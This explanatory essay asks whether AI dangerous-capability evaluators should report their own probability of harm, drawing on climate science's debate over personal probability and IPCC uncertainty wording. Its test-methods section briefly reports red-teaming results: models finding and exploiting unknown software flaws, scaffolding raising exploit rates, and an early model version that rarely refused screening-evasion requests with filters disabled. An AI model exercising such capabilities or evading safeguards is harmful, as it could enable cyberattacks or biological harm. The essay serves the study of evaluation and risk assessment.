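# Should AI evaluators give decision-makers their own probability of harm, or only test scores?

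## What a capability test reports and what a release decision needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside organisations sometimes run their own. Evaluators run and interpret the tests. Decision-makers, usually a company's leaders and in some places a public authority, choose whether to release the model, hold it back or add protections first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that these choices already rely partly on test results.

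*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the idea. It considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it distinguishes a model's abilities from its tendency to use them harmfully, which requires different tests.

A test result describes how a model performed on some tasks, but a release decision depends on how likely the model is to harm people once it is released. Someone has to estimate that likelihood from the test results, and it is an open question whether the evaluator should do it. Climate scientists have had a similar debate. In 2014 the statistician Jonathan Rougier and the climate scientist Michel Crucifix urged scientists who advise policymakers to state their own judgements.

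### The forms of test

The cheapest capability test is a set of questions with known answers. A model's benchmark score is its result on a fixed set of tasks, such as the share it answers correctly. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in specialised laboratory work. The leading model got 43.8% right, while virologists answering within their own areas of expertise got 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But Bengio and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions often let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut.

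Agent tasks come closer to real work. The evaluator gives the model a goal and software tools, lets it act over many steps and measures how far it gets. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Sequitur Research's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI included in the safety document it published with the model in November 2026. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and then design a way to validate its first findings.

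Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. A trial typically gives the model to some volunteers, withholds it from others and compares the two groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025.

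Most trials are far smaller. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes one laboratory trial with eight participants and another with ten. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, with no laboratory work, of whether the company's new model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a competitor's model, in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and contained a large outlier, but still concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Reflection treated the trial as one input to its risk assessment.

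In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and look for the worst thing they can get a model to do. Unlike a fixed question set, they can adapt to what they find. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing OpenAI's model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Such a discovery is strong evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the result depends on who is on the team, how long they have and what access they get.

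### Capability thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to connect test results to action. A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two: "High", at which a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical", at which it could open unprecedented new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its main tests by the threshold they inform, with separate groups for High and Critical biological capabilities.

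Placing a model above or below such a line already takes judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It reached a definite finding in September after gathering more evidence, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. The policy does not quantify "significantly", and Anthropic says it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision, and the company promises to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

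A threshold marks a level of ability, so it does not give the likelihood of harm either. A model just below the threshold, released to everyone without safeguards, may pose more danger than a model above it with good safeguards.

### From a score to a probability of harm

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, lay out the usual procedure for testing an existing model. Evaluators list the ways in which the model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which are manageable stand-ins for the dangerous activity, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer is supposed to act, for example by not releasing the model. If it fails, everyone tends to relax, and that relief depends on three assumptions:

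- The evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task could not manage the real one.
- The evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

The last of these has failed in a well-documented case. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a companion paper by the same two researchers, describes how GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a standard cybersecurity test. A later project gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model plan and use tools. It then exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. For misuse, evaluators need only draw out as much capability as an attacker could. That is a reasonable aim against amateurs, but much harder against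 a state agency or once anyone can download and modify the model.

A release decision also depends on whether the test resembles real use. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set. Real attacks do not come from that set. Two biology studies allow a direct comparison between computer tasks and laboratory work, because they used models of roughly the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices did questions and coding tasks on computers, and those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In a physical laboratory, Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Experts and skilled forecasters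 had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models may still have been useful, despite the laboratory result. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The two studies show that a large effect in an on-screen test can shrink in the laboratory, and nobody knew by how much until somebody ran the trial. A test can also underestimate the effect if real users find an approach that its designers never tried.

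If the evaluator settles both matters and knows what the model can do in practice, the probability of harm still depends on how many people want to cause harm on this scale, how skilled they are, and whether they would choose this model over other means. Shevlane and colleagues observe that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. A capability test gives no information about how many such groups exist.

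How much of a model's ability an attacker can use also depends on its safeguards, and on how long they hold once determined people look for ways around them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of one model with different protections switched on. With the external filters disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

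Finally, the evaluator has to ask how bad the result would be. "Serious harm" covers anything from a hospital losing its computers for a week to a pandemic, so a probability means little until somebody specifies the event.

Forecasting the abilities of models that do not yet exist is harder still, and Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions it depends on. Developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if evaluators have foreseen the relevant threats, the precursors are necessary for the dangerous abilities, the tests measure the precursors well and draw them out fully, and the precursors appear early enough for someone to notice in time. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable and use it to forecast accurately.

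Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Their proposal would make the reasoning behind a safety claim visible, but it would not by itself produce a probability. A decision-maker who reads that "the proxy tasks are probably valid" still has to work out how that uncertainty affects the chance of a catastrophe.

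### Probability as a betting rate

People use the word "probability" in two ways. One is for a long-run frequency, the share of times that something happens over many repetitions. For example, a fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six. The 60% on the question set is a long-run frequency, but the probability of harm from releasing a particular model is not, because the developer releases that model only once.

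A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly someone expects something, given what they know. It is standardly defined through bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 30 cents, your probability of rain is 0.3. These prices have to obey the rules of probability to avoid a guaranteed loss. Someone who pays 70 cents for a ticket on rain and 50 cents for a ticket on no rain has spent $1.20 on a pair that is certain to pay $1.

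You can estimate your probability of a rare harm by comparing it with a blind draw from an urn of 10,000 balls, one of them red. If you have no preference between winning a prize when the red ball is drawn and winning the same prize when the harm occurs, your probability of the harm is 0.01%. That probability has to reflect everything you are unsure about, including whether the test was any good. Two careful people can give different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they know different things and weigh them differently.

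### The break-even probability

An invented example shows why the number matters. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $100 million, and that the harm in question would cost $1 trillion. Let *p* be the probability that release brings about this harm when it would not otherwise have happened. The expected loss is *p* times $1 trillion, and it equals the benefit when

*p* = $100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

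Below that break-even probability the expected benefit is larger and the developer should release. Above it, the developer should not.

Suppose the model scores 60% on a set of questions about cyberattacks, and two evaluators see that score. Both break the probability of harm into three parts and multiply them.

| Invented estimates | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group makes a serious attempt with the model | 10% | 50% |
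| If so, it gets past the safeguards | 10% | 40% |
| If so, the model's help turns failure into a trillion-dollar success | 0.1% | 5% |
| Probability of harm | 0.001% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Decision | Release | Do not release |

The evaluators agree on every test result, but the release decision depends on the probability of harm, and their estimates of that differ by a factor of a thousand. Only the third row uses the test score, and even there, doubts about elicitation and realism limit what the score can show.

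The rule is crude. It treats a trillion-dollar loss as ten thousand times as bad as a $100 million loss, but a cautious decision-maker might count it as worse than that and release only at a lower *p*. It ignores intermediate options such as a limited release. It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, though much of the benefit may go to the company and most of the harm to everyone else. Still, anyone who accepts the rule and these stakes and releases the model is acting as if *p* were below 0.01%, even if they never state a number.

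The evaluator could give decision-makers only the test scores. Other researchers can check scores more easily than anything else in the chain, but the remaining steps then fall to people who usually know less about the test than the evaluator does. The evaluator could instead give a verbal risk rating, such as "very low", with or without a numerical range. That requires working through the steps, but without a range, A and B might both write "very low", and a decision-maker whose break-even point is 0.01% could not tell their views apart. If the evaluator gives a probability, the decision-maker can compare it directly with the break-even point. But because the events are so rare, checking the probability against what happens would take thousands of releases, and the evaluator would have to defend a figure that a competent colleague, looking at the same scores, might put a thousand times higher.

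## The climate essay that asked scientists to own their judgements

Climate scientists also have to turn what their instruments show into what a decision-maker needs to know. Their main instrument is the climate simulator, a computer program that calculates how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land change under given conditions. Its output describes what happens inside the program, but a government deciding how high to build a flood barrier needs to know how far the water will rise in the real estuary.

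In *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, Rougier and Crucifix (2014) argue that academic climate science prepares its researchers badly for that step, because research centres put too much of their money into more detailed simulators and many scientists dislike the idea that uncertainty about the climate is subjective. They admit to being more polemical than they would be in an academic paper. They had drafted nearly the same text in 2012 (Rougier and Crucifix, 2012), and the final version appeared as a chapter in *Climate Modeling* (Rougier and Crucifix, 2018).

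### Twelve charts for a policymaker

Climate science was a mature field before climate change became an urgent public concern, and its main aim was to explain how patterns in nature, such as the periodic Pacific warming called El Niño, follow from basic physics. A simulator that divides the planet into smaller cells reproduces more of these patterns, and finer detail seems to have helped weather forecasters too. But Rougier and Crucifix doubt that a lack of detail is what limits climate projections. Living things and chemical processes have very little effect on the weather over a week but a large effect on the climate over a century. Adding ecosystems to a simulator is difficult, introduces more uncertain quantities, and can make the results worse until scientists have tuned those quantities.

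For policy, the essay proposes starting from the decision. It presents a table with a row for each thing a government might do: nothing, put a price on carbon, regulate, or engineer the climate directly. The columns are scenarios outside the government's control: business as usual, high population growth, and a hopeful one called "Technology bails us out". Each of the twelve cells holds a small chart of how much the world might warm by 2100, on a scale from zero to five degrees. The charts are fictitious, and in practice they would preferably show losses instead of temperatures.

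Each chart has to show total uncertainty, meaning everything still uncertain once the row and column are fixed. A policymaker can't leave out the ice sheets just because nobody simulates them well, since the sea will still rise if they melt faster than expected. The climate's natural fluctuations, which detailed simulators estimate well, make up only a tiny part of the total over a century. Ignorance about ice sheets and about life on land and in the sea contributes far more.

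Simulators can help to fill in the table if scientists run them many times with different settings, chosen to cover every way the climate might plausibly behave. Rougier and Crucifix calculate that four interventions, three scenarios, 100 versions of the simulator and 90 years per run would require 108,000 simulated years, or about 120,000 including the time each version needs to settle down. A leading simulator at the time could run about 100 simulated years a month, so one research centre would need about a century. Ten years might be enough if all the centres shared the work, and less if computers got faster and the centres didn't use the extra speed for finer detail. They call even 100 versions "woefully small" because a detailed simulator has more than a hundred uncertain settings, some of which may interact.

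Scientists instead had a collection of whichever simulators the research centres chose to contribute. The essay compares this to studying a population by stopping the next hundred people who pass a lamp-post. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, explain why such a collection is a poor guide to uncertainty. Each centre builds its simulator to give the best projection it can, so the collection contains many best guesses and few explorations of the extremes. The simulators also share code and assumptions, and can therefore share mistakes, so agreement among nine out of ten does not make a result 90% likely.

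### Why the probability has to be somebody's

The charts in the table need probabilities, and statisticians disagree about what a probability is. Rougier and Crucifix consider three main interpretations and reject two.

They first reject the view that a probability is an objective feature of the world, such as a long-run frequency. Most uncertainty about the future climate comes from limited knowledge, and more research or harder thinking could reduce it. For example, studying ice sheets can change how unsure you are about the sea level in 2100, whereas a fair die shows a six equally often however much you study it. Governments pay for climate research partly to reduce uncertainty, so the authors think nobody should dispute this step.

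The second view treats probability as an extension of logic, with rules that determine how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. The starting probabilities are supposed to come from self-evident features of the problem, such as symmetry. This works for a die, because its six faces are alike, but it is hard to see which symmetry would give a starting probability for the highest water level in the Thames Estuary in 2100.

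That leaves personal probability, which is defined by a betting rate. Rougier and Crucifix suggest asking an expert whether he would bet at the odds he has just given. They say his answer "could be very revealing", though they do not think bets are the test of every probability.

The essay explicitly compares only kinds of probability, so it assumes without argument that a probability is better than other ways of expressing uncertainty. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues reject that assumption in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*. A scientist may think one simulator better than another and still have no particular degree of confidence that either is good. If you press him for a number he will give one, but it will be more definite than his opinion. A supporter of personal probability can answer that the government has to choose a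 height for the flood barrier anyway, and that its choice will imply a view of the odds. That is a reason for somebody to settle on a number, but it does not show that the scientist already had one.

Many physical scientists object instead that "subjective" sounds like the opposite of scientific. Rougier and Crucifix suspect that these scientists are confusing subjectivity with letting one's own interests shape the findings, which would violate the scientific ideal of disinterestedness. A probability is subjective because it depends on what a particular person knows, but that person can still be disinterested in arriving at it. Scientists who report an honest opinion are not violating the ideal, as they would be if they exaggerated a danger to get attention.

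The essay calls the underlying mistake the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E.T. Jaynes's term for treating your own state of knowledge as a feature of the outside world. "The uncertainty in the water level is one metre" sounds like the same kind of statement as "the channel is one mile wide", but a better-informed colleague's uncertainty about the same water level may be half a metre. Rougier and Crucifix think that scientists make this mistake whenever they speak of "the uncertainty" without saying whose it is.

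They find a less obvious form of it in the word "assumption". A scientist may assume that the ocean obeys a simplified equation, meaning that the real ocean behaves much like an imaginary one that is easier to study. He can't in the same sense assume that the water level in 2100 follows a bell curve, because the curve describes his own expectations. He can only judge that it describes them well. This matters to whoever relies on the result, because people tend to accept an assumption as part of the method but ask who made a judgement and why. In slides for a workshop on climate and the economy, Crucifix, Rougier and Jebeile (2019) went further and said that the simplifications that go into a model are not judgements about the real world at all.

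The essay's main example is the 2010 guidance on expressing uncertainty that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave its report writers. The guidance included a scale of likelihood words but never defined probability. Rougier and Crucifix conclude that the omission was deliberate, because a definition in terms of personal belief would have caused an outcry. This is a guess about motives, and they offer no testimony for it. Their practical complaint doesn't depend on that guess. A policymaker can't tell what to do with a number if ten scientists give it to her and each means something different by it.

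### The risk manager, the expert and the auditor

The essay borrows three roles from decision analysis to work out what such a policymaker should ask for. A risk manager chooses what to do on behalf of stakeholders, who pay her and will also pay for whatever she chooses. The stakeholders appoint an auditor, and she has to convince the auditor that she chose well.

Asked how high the Thames might reach in 2100, the risk manager might say that she had no idea, but perhaps no lower than today and no more than two metres higher. She can do better by consulting an expert, whom Rougier and Crucifix define as someone whose judgements she accepts as her own. This definition is demanding because she must adopt the expert's number, rather than weigh it against hers or treat it as one more piece of evidence. She must then defend to the auditor both her choice of expert and how she obtained the judgement.

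Scientists who want to influence policy are therefore competing for the job of expert, and the essay lists three things a risk manager needs from them.

### Answer the question

The risk manager asked about the real estuary, so the answer has to cover total uncertainty. Scientists often shrink their uncertainty by attaching a condition. This is harmless when the risk manager set the condition herself, for example by asking about one particular scenario, but other conditions replace her question with an easier one. According to the essay, speakers often qualify a result with "assuming that the simulator is correct", although everyone knows that it is not. If the scientist who works with the simulator won't estimate how far off it might be, the risk manager has no chance of doing so.

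An invented calculation shows how much the condition can hide. Suppose a scientist gives a 5% chance of the water rising more than two metres if the simulator is good enough for the purpose. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it is, and if it isn't he would put the chance of such a rise at 30%. His own probability is then

(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 4% + 6% = 10%.

Anyone who hears only the first figure will think the danger half as likely as the scientist does. Some years before, in *Probabilistic Inference for Future Climate Using an Ensemble of Climate Model Evaluations*, Rougier had made the general point that any statement about the climate made using a climate model has to include an assessment of the model's imperfections.

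Some conditions come out only after the forecast fails, when the expert explains that he was, of course, assuming the simulator was right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock documented this habit among political and economic forecasters. A risk manager can't find all these conditions herself, but other climate scientists might. Rougier and Crucifix therefore recommend expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts, with a facilitator and a group that meets over several days. They argue that online surveys are no substitute because the people who don't reply may hold different views from those who do.

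The essay acknowledges that an honest scientist who takes everything into account may end up with a range so wide that it covers the outcomes of every policy, which does not help the risk manager choose between them. The manager may then prefer a rival who offers a narrower range and presents it as a sign of superior expertise.

Part of this problem comes from the way she asks the question. Suppose warming could be anything from one to five degrees without a carbon price, and the price would lower it by half a degree in every case. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, yet the policy certainly helps. Asking about the difference between the policies would show this, and running the same simulator settings with and without the carbon price could help to answer that question. The difference doesn't help a planner choosing the height of a wall, because she needs the level itself.

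### Own the judgement

An expert can also avoid commitment by quoting someone else's view. The essay's example is a scientist who begins "according to the recent IPCC report". If the figure turns out to be wrong, he can say he was only quoting it. Rougier and Crucifix think the risk manager should treat such an answer as worthless.

They call the panel's reports valuable sources of information, but complain that "no one owns the judgements in them". A sensible risk manager would consult a climate scientist who has read the reports and knows how the panel works and the culture of the field. If she simply treats the reports as her expert, she is following the old office saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM, and choosing an option she is unlikely to be blamed for.

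A figure that many specialists have argued over is evidence even if no individual will take responsibility for it, so "worthless" is too strong. A careful reader may do better relying on that figure than on one confident scientist's opinion. But the risk manager still lacks someone who can tell her whether the figure covers everything relevant to her decision, and who will change it if it doesn't.

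To own a judgement in the essay's sense, scientists must be willing to answer for it and must understand where it came from well enough to estimate how wrong it might be. They may be unable to reach that understanding when the judgement relies on a large simulator. Knowledge of the future climate draws on simulation, modern measurements, and traces of past climates in ice, sediment and tree rings, each the work of large teams. People have probably caught the worst errors in a simulator's core because it is heavily used. But for each experiment, someone also writes small programs to load the right files and extract the right results. These programs are often used only once, have little documentation, and pass from one scientist to another. Someone can easily load the wrong file, and tracing a strange result back to that mistake can take weeks.

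Rougier and Crucifix conclude that a single scientist can't own an artefact as complex as a large simulator. Jebeile and Crucifix later added another reason, arguing that a climate model can be seen as an accumulation of expert judgements, built up over years as many people decided what to represent and how. Crucifix and colleagues note that nobody can trace the history of tuning and priorities behind a model. A scientist who reports its output is therefore already passing on other people's judgements.

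The essay offers two remedies. One is the designed set of simulator runs, which would show a scientist how much the answer depends on choices that others made. The other is to use small models with a few equations, like those researchers use to study the cycle of ice ages. One person can write such a model, check every line and run it for millions of simulated years. Builders of large simulators will object that it leaves out most of the physics. The essay replies that large simulators had not clearly beaten simple statistical methods at predicting El Niño. But those were seasonal forecasts, which are weak evidence about which kind of model to trust for the year 2100. Small models also can't supply much of the local detail that someone planning a flood barrier wants, so a scientist may have to choose between a model he understands and one that addresses the question.

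### Be coherent

Coherence means following the rules of probability, and even professionals break them. Rougier and Crucifix mention doctors who struggle with elementary calculations about medical tests, and the prosecutor's fallacy in court. Suppose a DNA profile fits one person in a million, and police find a match by searching a city of five million. About five residents would match by chance, so the match alone leaves considerable doubt about the suspect's guilt. The fallacy is to treat one in a million as the chance that the suspect is innocent. Experts also tend to change their minds too little when they get new evidence. Tetlock found this by comparing his forecasters' revisions with those prescribed by Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability.

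The authors ask for coherence but warn against being too impressed by it. In their view, probability calculus is only a model of reasoning, and like other models it simplifies. They borrow the statistician L.J. Savage's distinction between the small world in which calculations are made, a list of possibilities drawn up in advance, and the grand world in which decisions are made, which includes whatever the list omits. A small-world calculation should inform the expert's final probability but need not equal it, and an assessment that follows the formal rules exactly is probably too simple.

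Crucifix and colleagues made the same point more bluntly in their 2019 slides, saying that Bayesian methods guarantee coherence, "not good judgements". They are also more cautious about numbers there than the essay is. They warn that it is hard, and even dangerous, to take probabilities too seriously for surprises such as an abrupt shift in the climate. They recommend preparing a response in advance, as airlines do with safety instructions. This concession matters because a surprise may be what the risk manager fears most.

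### An imagined answer for the Thames

The essay closes with a story in which you are a climate scientist who has accepted all three demands and spent two intense days in an elicitation session. You come out with a 95% interval for the highest water level in the Thames Estuary in 2100, from 0.5 to 2.75 metres above today's. You see a 2.5% chance that the level will be below that range and a 2.5% chance that it will be above it. Your interval is wider than the one you arrived with, because the discussion made you notice things you had left out.

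Rougier and Crucifix imagined the session and invented the numbers, so the story isn't evidence that elicitation improves accuracy. It does show the sort of answer they want and how it could matter. The risk manager's own guess ran from no change to a rise of two metres. The expert's interval is slightly wider but would still be useful to her because it sits higher, which means a barrier built for two metres might be too low. She also learns how much probability lies outside the interval, which her own guess didn't specify.

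The imaginary scientist then considers what would help most at a second session in 2020. The essay predicts that the field will supply about 30 more runs of slightly more detailed simulators. The scientist would prefer hundreds of runs for each scenario on a coarser simulator, with the uncertain settings deliberately varied.

### The argument in five premises

The following argument is a reconstruction of Rougier and Crucifix's case, which they do not lay out formally. The numbering and wording are not theirs.

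1. The decision turns on total uncertainty.
2. Only someone's personal probability can express total uncertainty.
3. The decision-maker needs a judgement that someone answers for.
4. Careful elicitation makes expert judgement better than the decision-maker's own guess.
5. The decision-maker chooses and checks the expert in a way that rewards accuracy.

If all five hold, an expert who advises on a decision should state his own probability of the outcomes that matter, with nothing left out, and be accountable for it. The authors do not discuss AI, but they think many of their observations would apply with little change to natural hazards and to risks from radiation and environmental poisons.

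The essay argues for the first three premises and mostly assumes the last two. To support the fourth, it cites work on natural hazards, where experts' probabilities can change a good deal during a careful group session. But such a change doesn't show that the probabilities became more accurate.

Katzav and colleagues dispute this premise as well as the second. They think a good reason to trust a probability forecast is either a record of similar forecasts checked against events or a theory so well confirmed that it shows how far the model can go wrong. Weather forecasters have such a record, but climate scientists looking decades ahead have neither, so they don't know what possibilities their simulators have missed, and discussion among experts won't reveal them. Katzav and colleagues would prefer scientists not to give probability distributions for the future climate. Their fallback for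 those who still do so is to draw on experts with diverse views and warn users that the result is unreliable to an unknown degree.

One can accept the case for experts and still reject the case for a single probability. Erica Thompson, an author of that paper, also wrote *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* with Frigg and Helgeson. It sides with the essay on expertise, arguing that planners too often accept simulator output uncritically and that subjective expert judgement should be central to local projections. The fourth premise could therefore be true even if the second is false, because experts could give the risk manager their judgement in a form other than a single probability.

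The fifth premise has the least support, and the authors' own worry about overconfident rivals counts against it. In their scheme, the auditor has to be satisfied with how the risk manager chose her expert and ran the elicitation, which are both matters of procedure. Nobody can compare the expert's interval with the highest water level of 2100 until that year, decades after the barrier is built. Until then, an expert whose interval is much too narrow can pass the audit as easily as one whose interval is right.

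## How the UN climate panel words its uncertainty

Rougier and Crucifix complained that nobody owns the judgements in the IPCC's reports. The way the panel works makes this hard to avoid. According to the decision theorists Bradley, Helgeson and Hill in *Climate Change Assessments*, more than 800 lead authors and review editors worked on its fifth assessment. The panel does no research of its own, so their job was to agree on what other people's research showed. Governments that disagree about climate policy all have to use the result, and any of them could dismiss one scientist's betting odds as personal opinion. The panel therefore gives a collective judgement, in terms it defines in advance.

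### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the system that Rougier and Crucifix criticised. One of its two scales, the likelihood scale, attaches a range of probabilities to each of seven terms.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
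| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors who know enough should give a narrower range or a full probability distribution instead of a word. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

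A likelihood can come from statistics, simulator runs or expert opinion. This supports part of Rougier and Crucifix's complaint, because a reader who sees the word "likely" can't tell whether it reflects a share of simulator runs or the odds at which the authors would bet. But the guidance also applies the scale to single events, so not every likelihood can be a long-run frequency.

The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence without a formula, so two teams could reach different levels from the same ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so "high confidence"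 does not stand for 80% or any other number.

The panel lets its authors make more precise claims when they know more. If they understand a process poorly, they describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. If they know that a quantity will rise but not by how much, they can add a level of confidence. They use the likelihood scale only when they can defend a probability. A likelihood given without a confidence level implies that confidence is high or very high.

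Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that members of a team write down their own assessments before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They recommend formal expert elicitation "when appropriate". The chapter must always contain a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding.

The panel kept both scales for its Sixth Assessment Report, with the same terms and percentages. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of that report, cites research showing that the shared language had made findings easier to compare across subjects. It also notes that the system has no label for deep uncertainty, which arises when experts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. One example is long-run sea level rise if the ice sheets become unstable, which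 Rougier and Crucifix said a planner can't leave out. For such cases, the report describes how an unlikely but very damaging outcome might unfold.

### One finding on both scales

Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the panel's 2021 report on the physical science, Allan, Arias and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C. They put the "likely" range at 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence. The "very likely" range runs from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with medium confidence.

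In that report, a "likely" range has an estimated 66% chance of containing the true value and a "very likely" range has a 90% chance. The report therefore implies a 34% chance that sensitivity lies outside 2.5 to 4°C and a 10% chance that it lies outside 2 to 5°C. The summary does not give the split of that 10% between the two ends, but an even split would mean a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C.

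The planner can tell from the different confidence levels that the case against very high values is weaker than the case against very low ones. The box that explains the two scales originally gave the range without any confidence levels, and the IPCC later corrected it to a version with one for each end. But a planner still can't tell whether "medium confidence" means she should use 5%, 8% or 15% for the chance of exceeding 5°C. An expert of the kind Rougier and Crucifix wanted would have included the doubt behind "medium confidence" in the number, as the scientist in the flood example did with his doubts about the simulator.

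The finding does address another of their worries, that scientists would pass off simulator output as advice. The newest simulators had a higher average sensitivity than the panel's best estimate, and their results spread wider than its "very likely" range. The panel gave a lower and narrower range because it also considered measured warming, traces of ancient climates and the physics of the processes involved. Its range is therefore a judgement about the real climate, although no single person claims it.

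### What readers make of the words

A defined vocabulary works only if readers use the definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether they do with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, aged 18 to 71. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some with the likelihood term changed. In one, the panel called it "very likely" that heatwaves would continue to become more frequent. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

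One group saw only the words. A second could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it. The results for the first two groups show how well the panel's usual presentation works. The percentages below are the shares of people whose average range for a term, across the sentences that used it, fell entirely within the IPCC's range.

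| Term | Official meaning | Words only | Definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, and most people's ranges at least overlapped with the official ones. But for "very unlikely", which officially means a probability below 10%, about half of each group gave a range entirely above 10%. People's best estimates were too close to the middle of the scale, which made likely events seem less likely and unlikely events seem more likely.

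Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as the statement that it is very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". This could have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

In 2014, Budescu and a larger team published a similar study with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. The IPCC chapter reports a total of 10,792 responses and accepts the main result, that lay readers interpret the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than intended, even after seeing the definitions.

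Printing the percentages beside the words helped in both studies. In the 2014 study, it brought readers closer to the official meanings in every sample, helped them tell the terms apart, and made interpretations more alike across languages. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) noted that the panel's summaries gave the numbers in a footnote, when the panel could simply have added "> 90%" after "very likely". In material for an IPCC (2016) meeting in Oslo, Budescu proposed printing a range with each term and letting authors narrow it when their data allowed. The Sixth Assessment chapter called including the numbers every time impractical but gave no reason, and the 2021 summary again put the definitions in a footnote.

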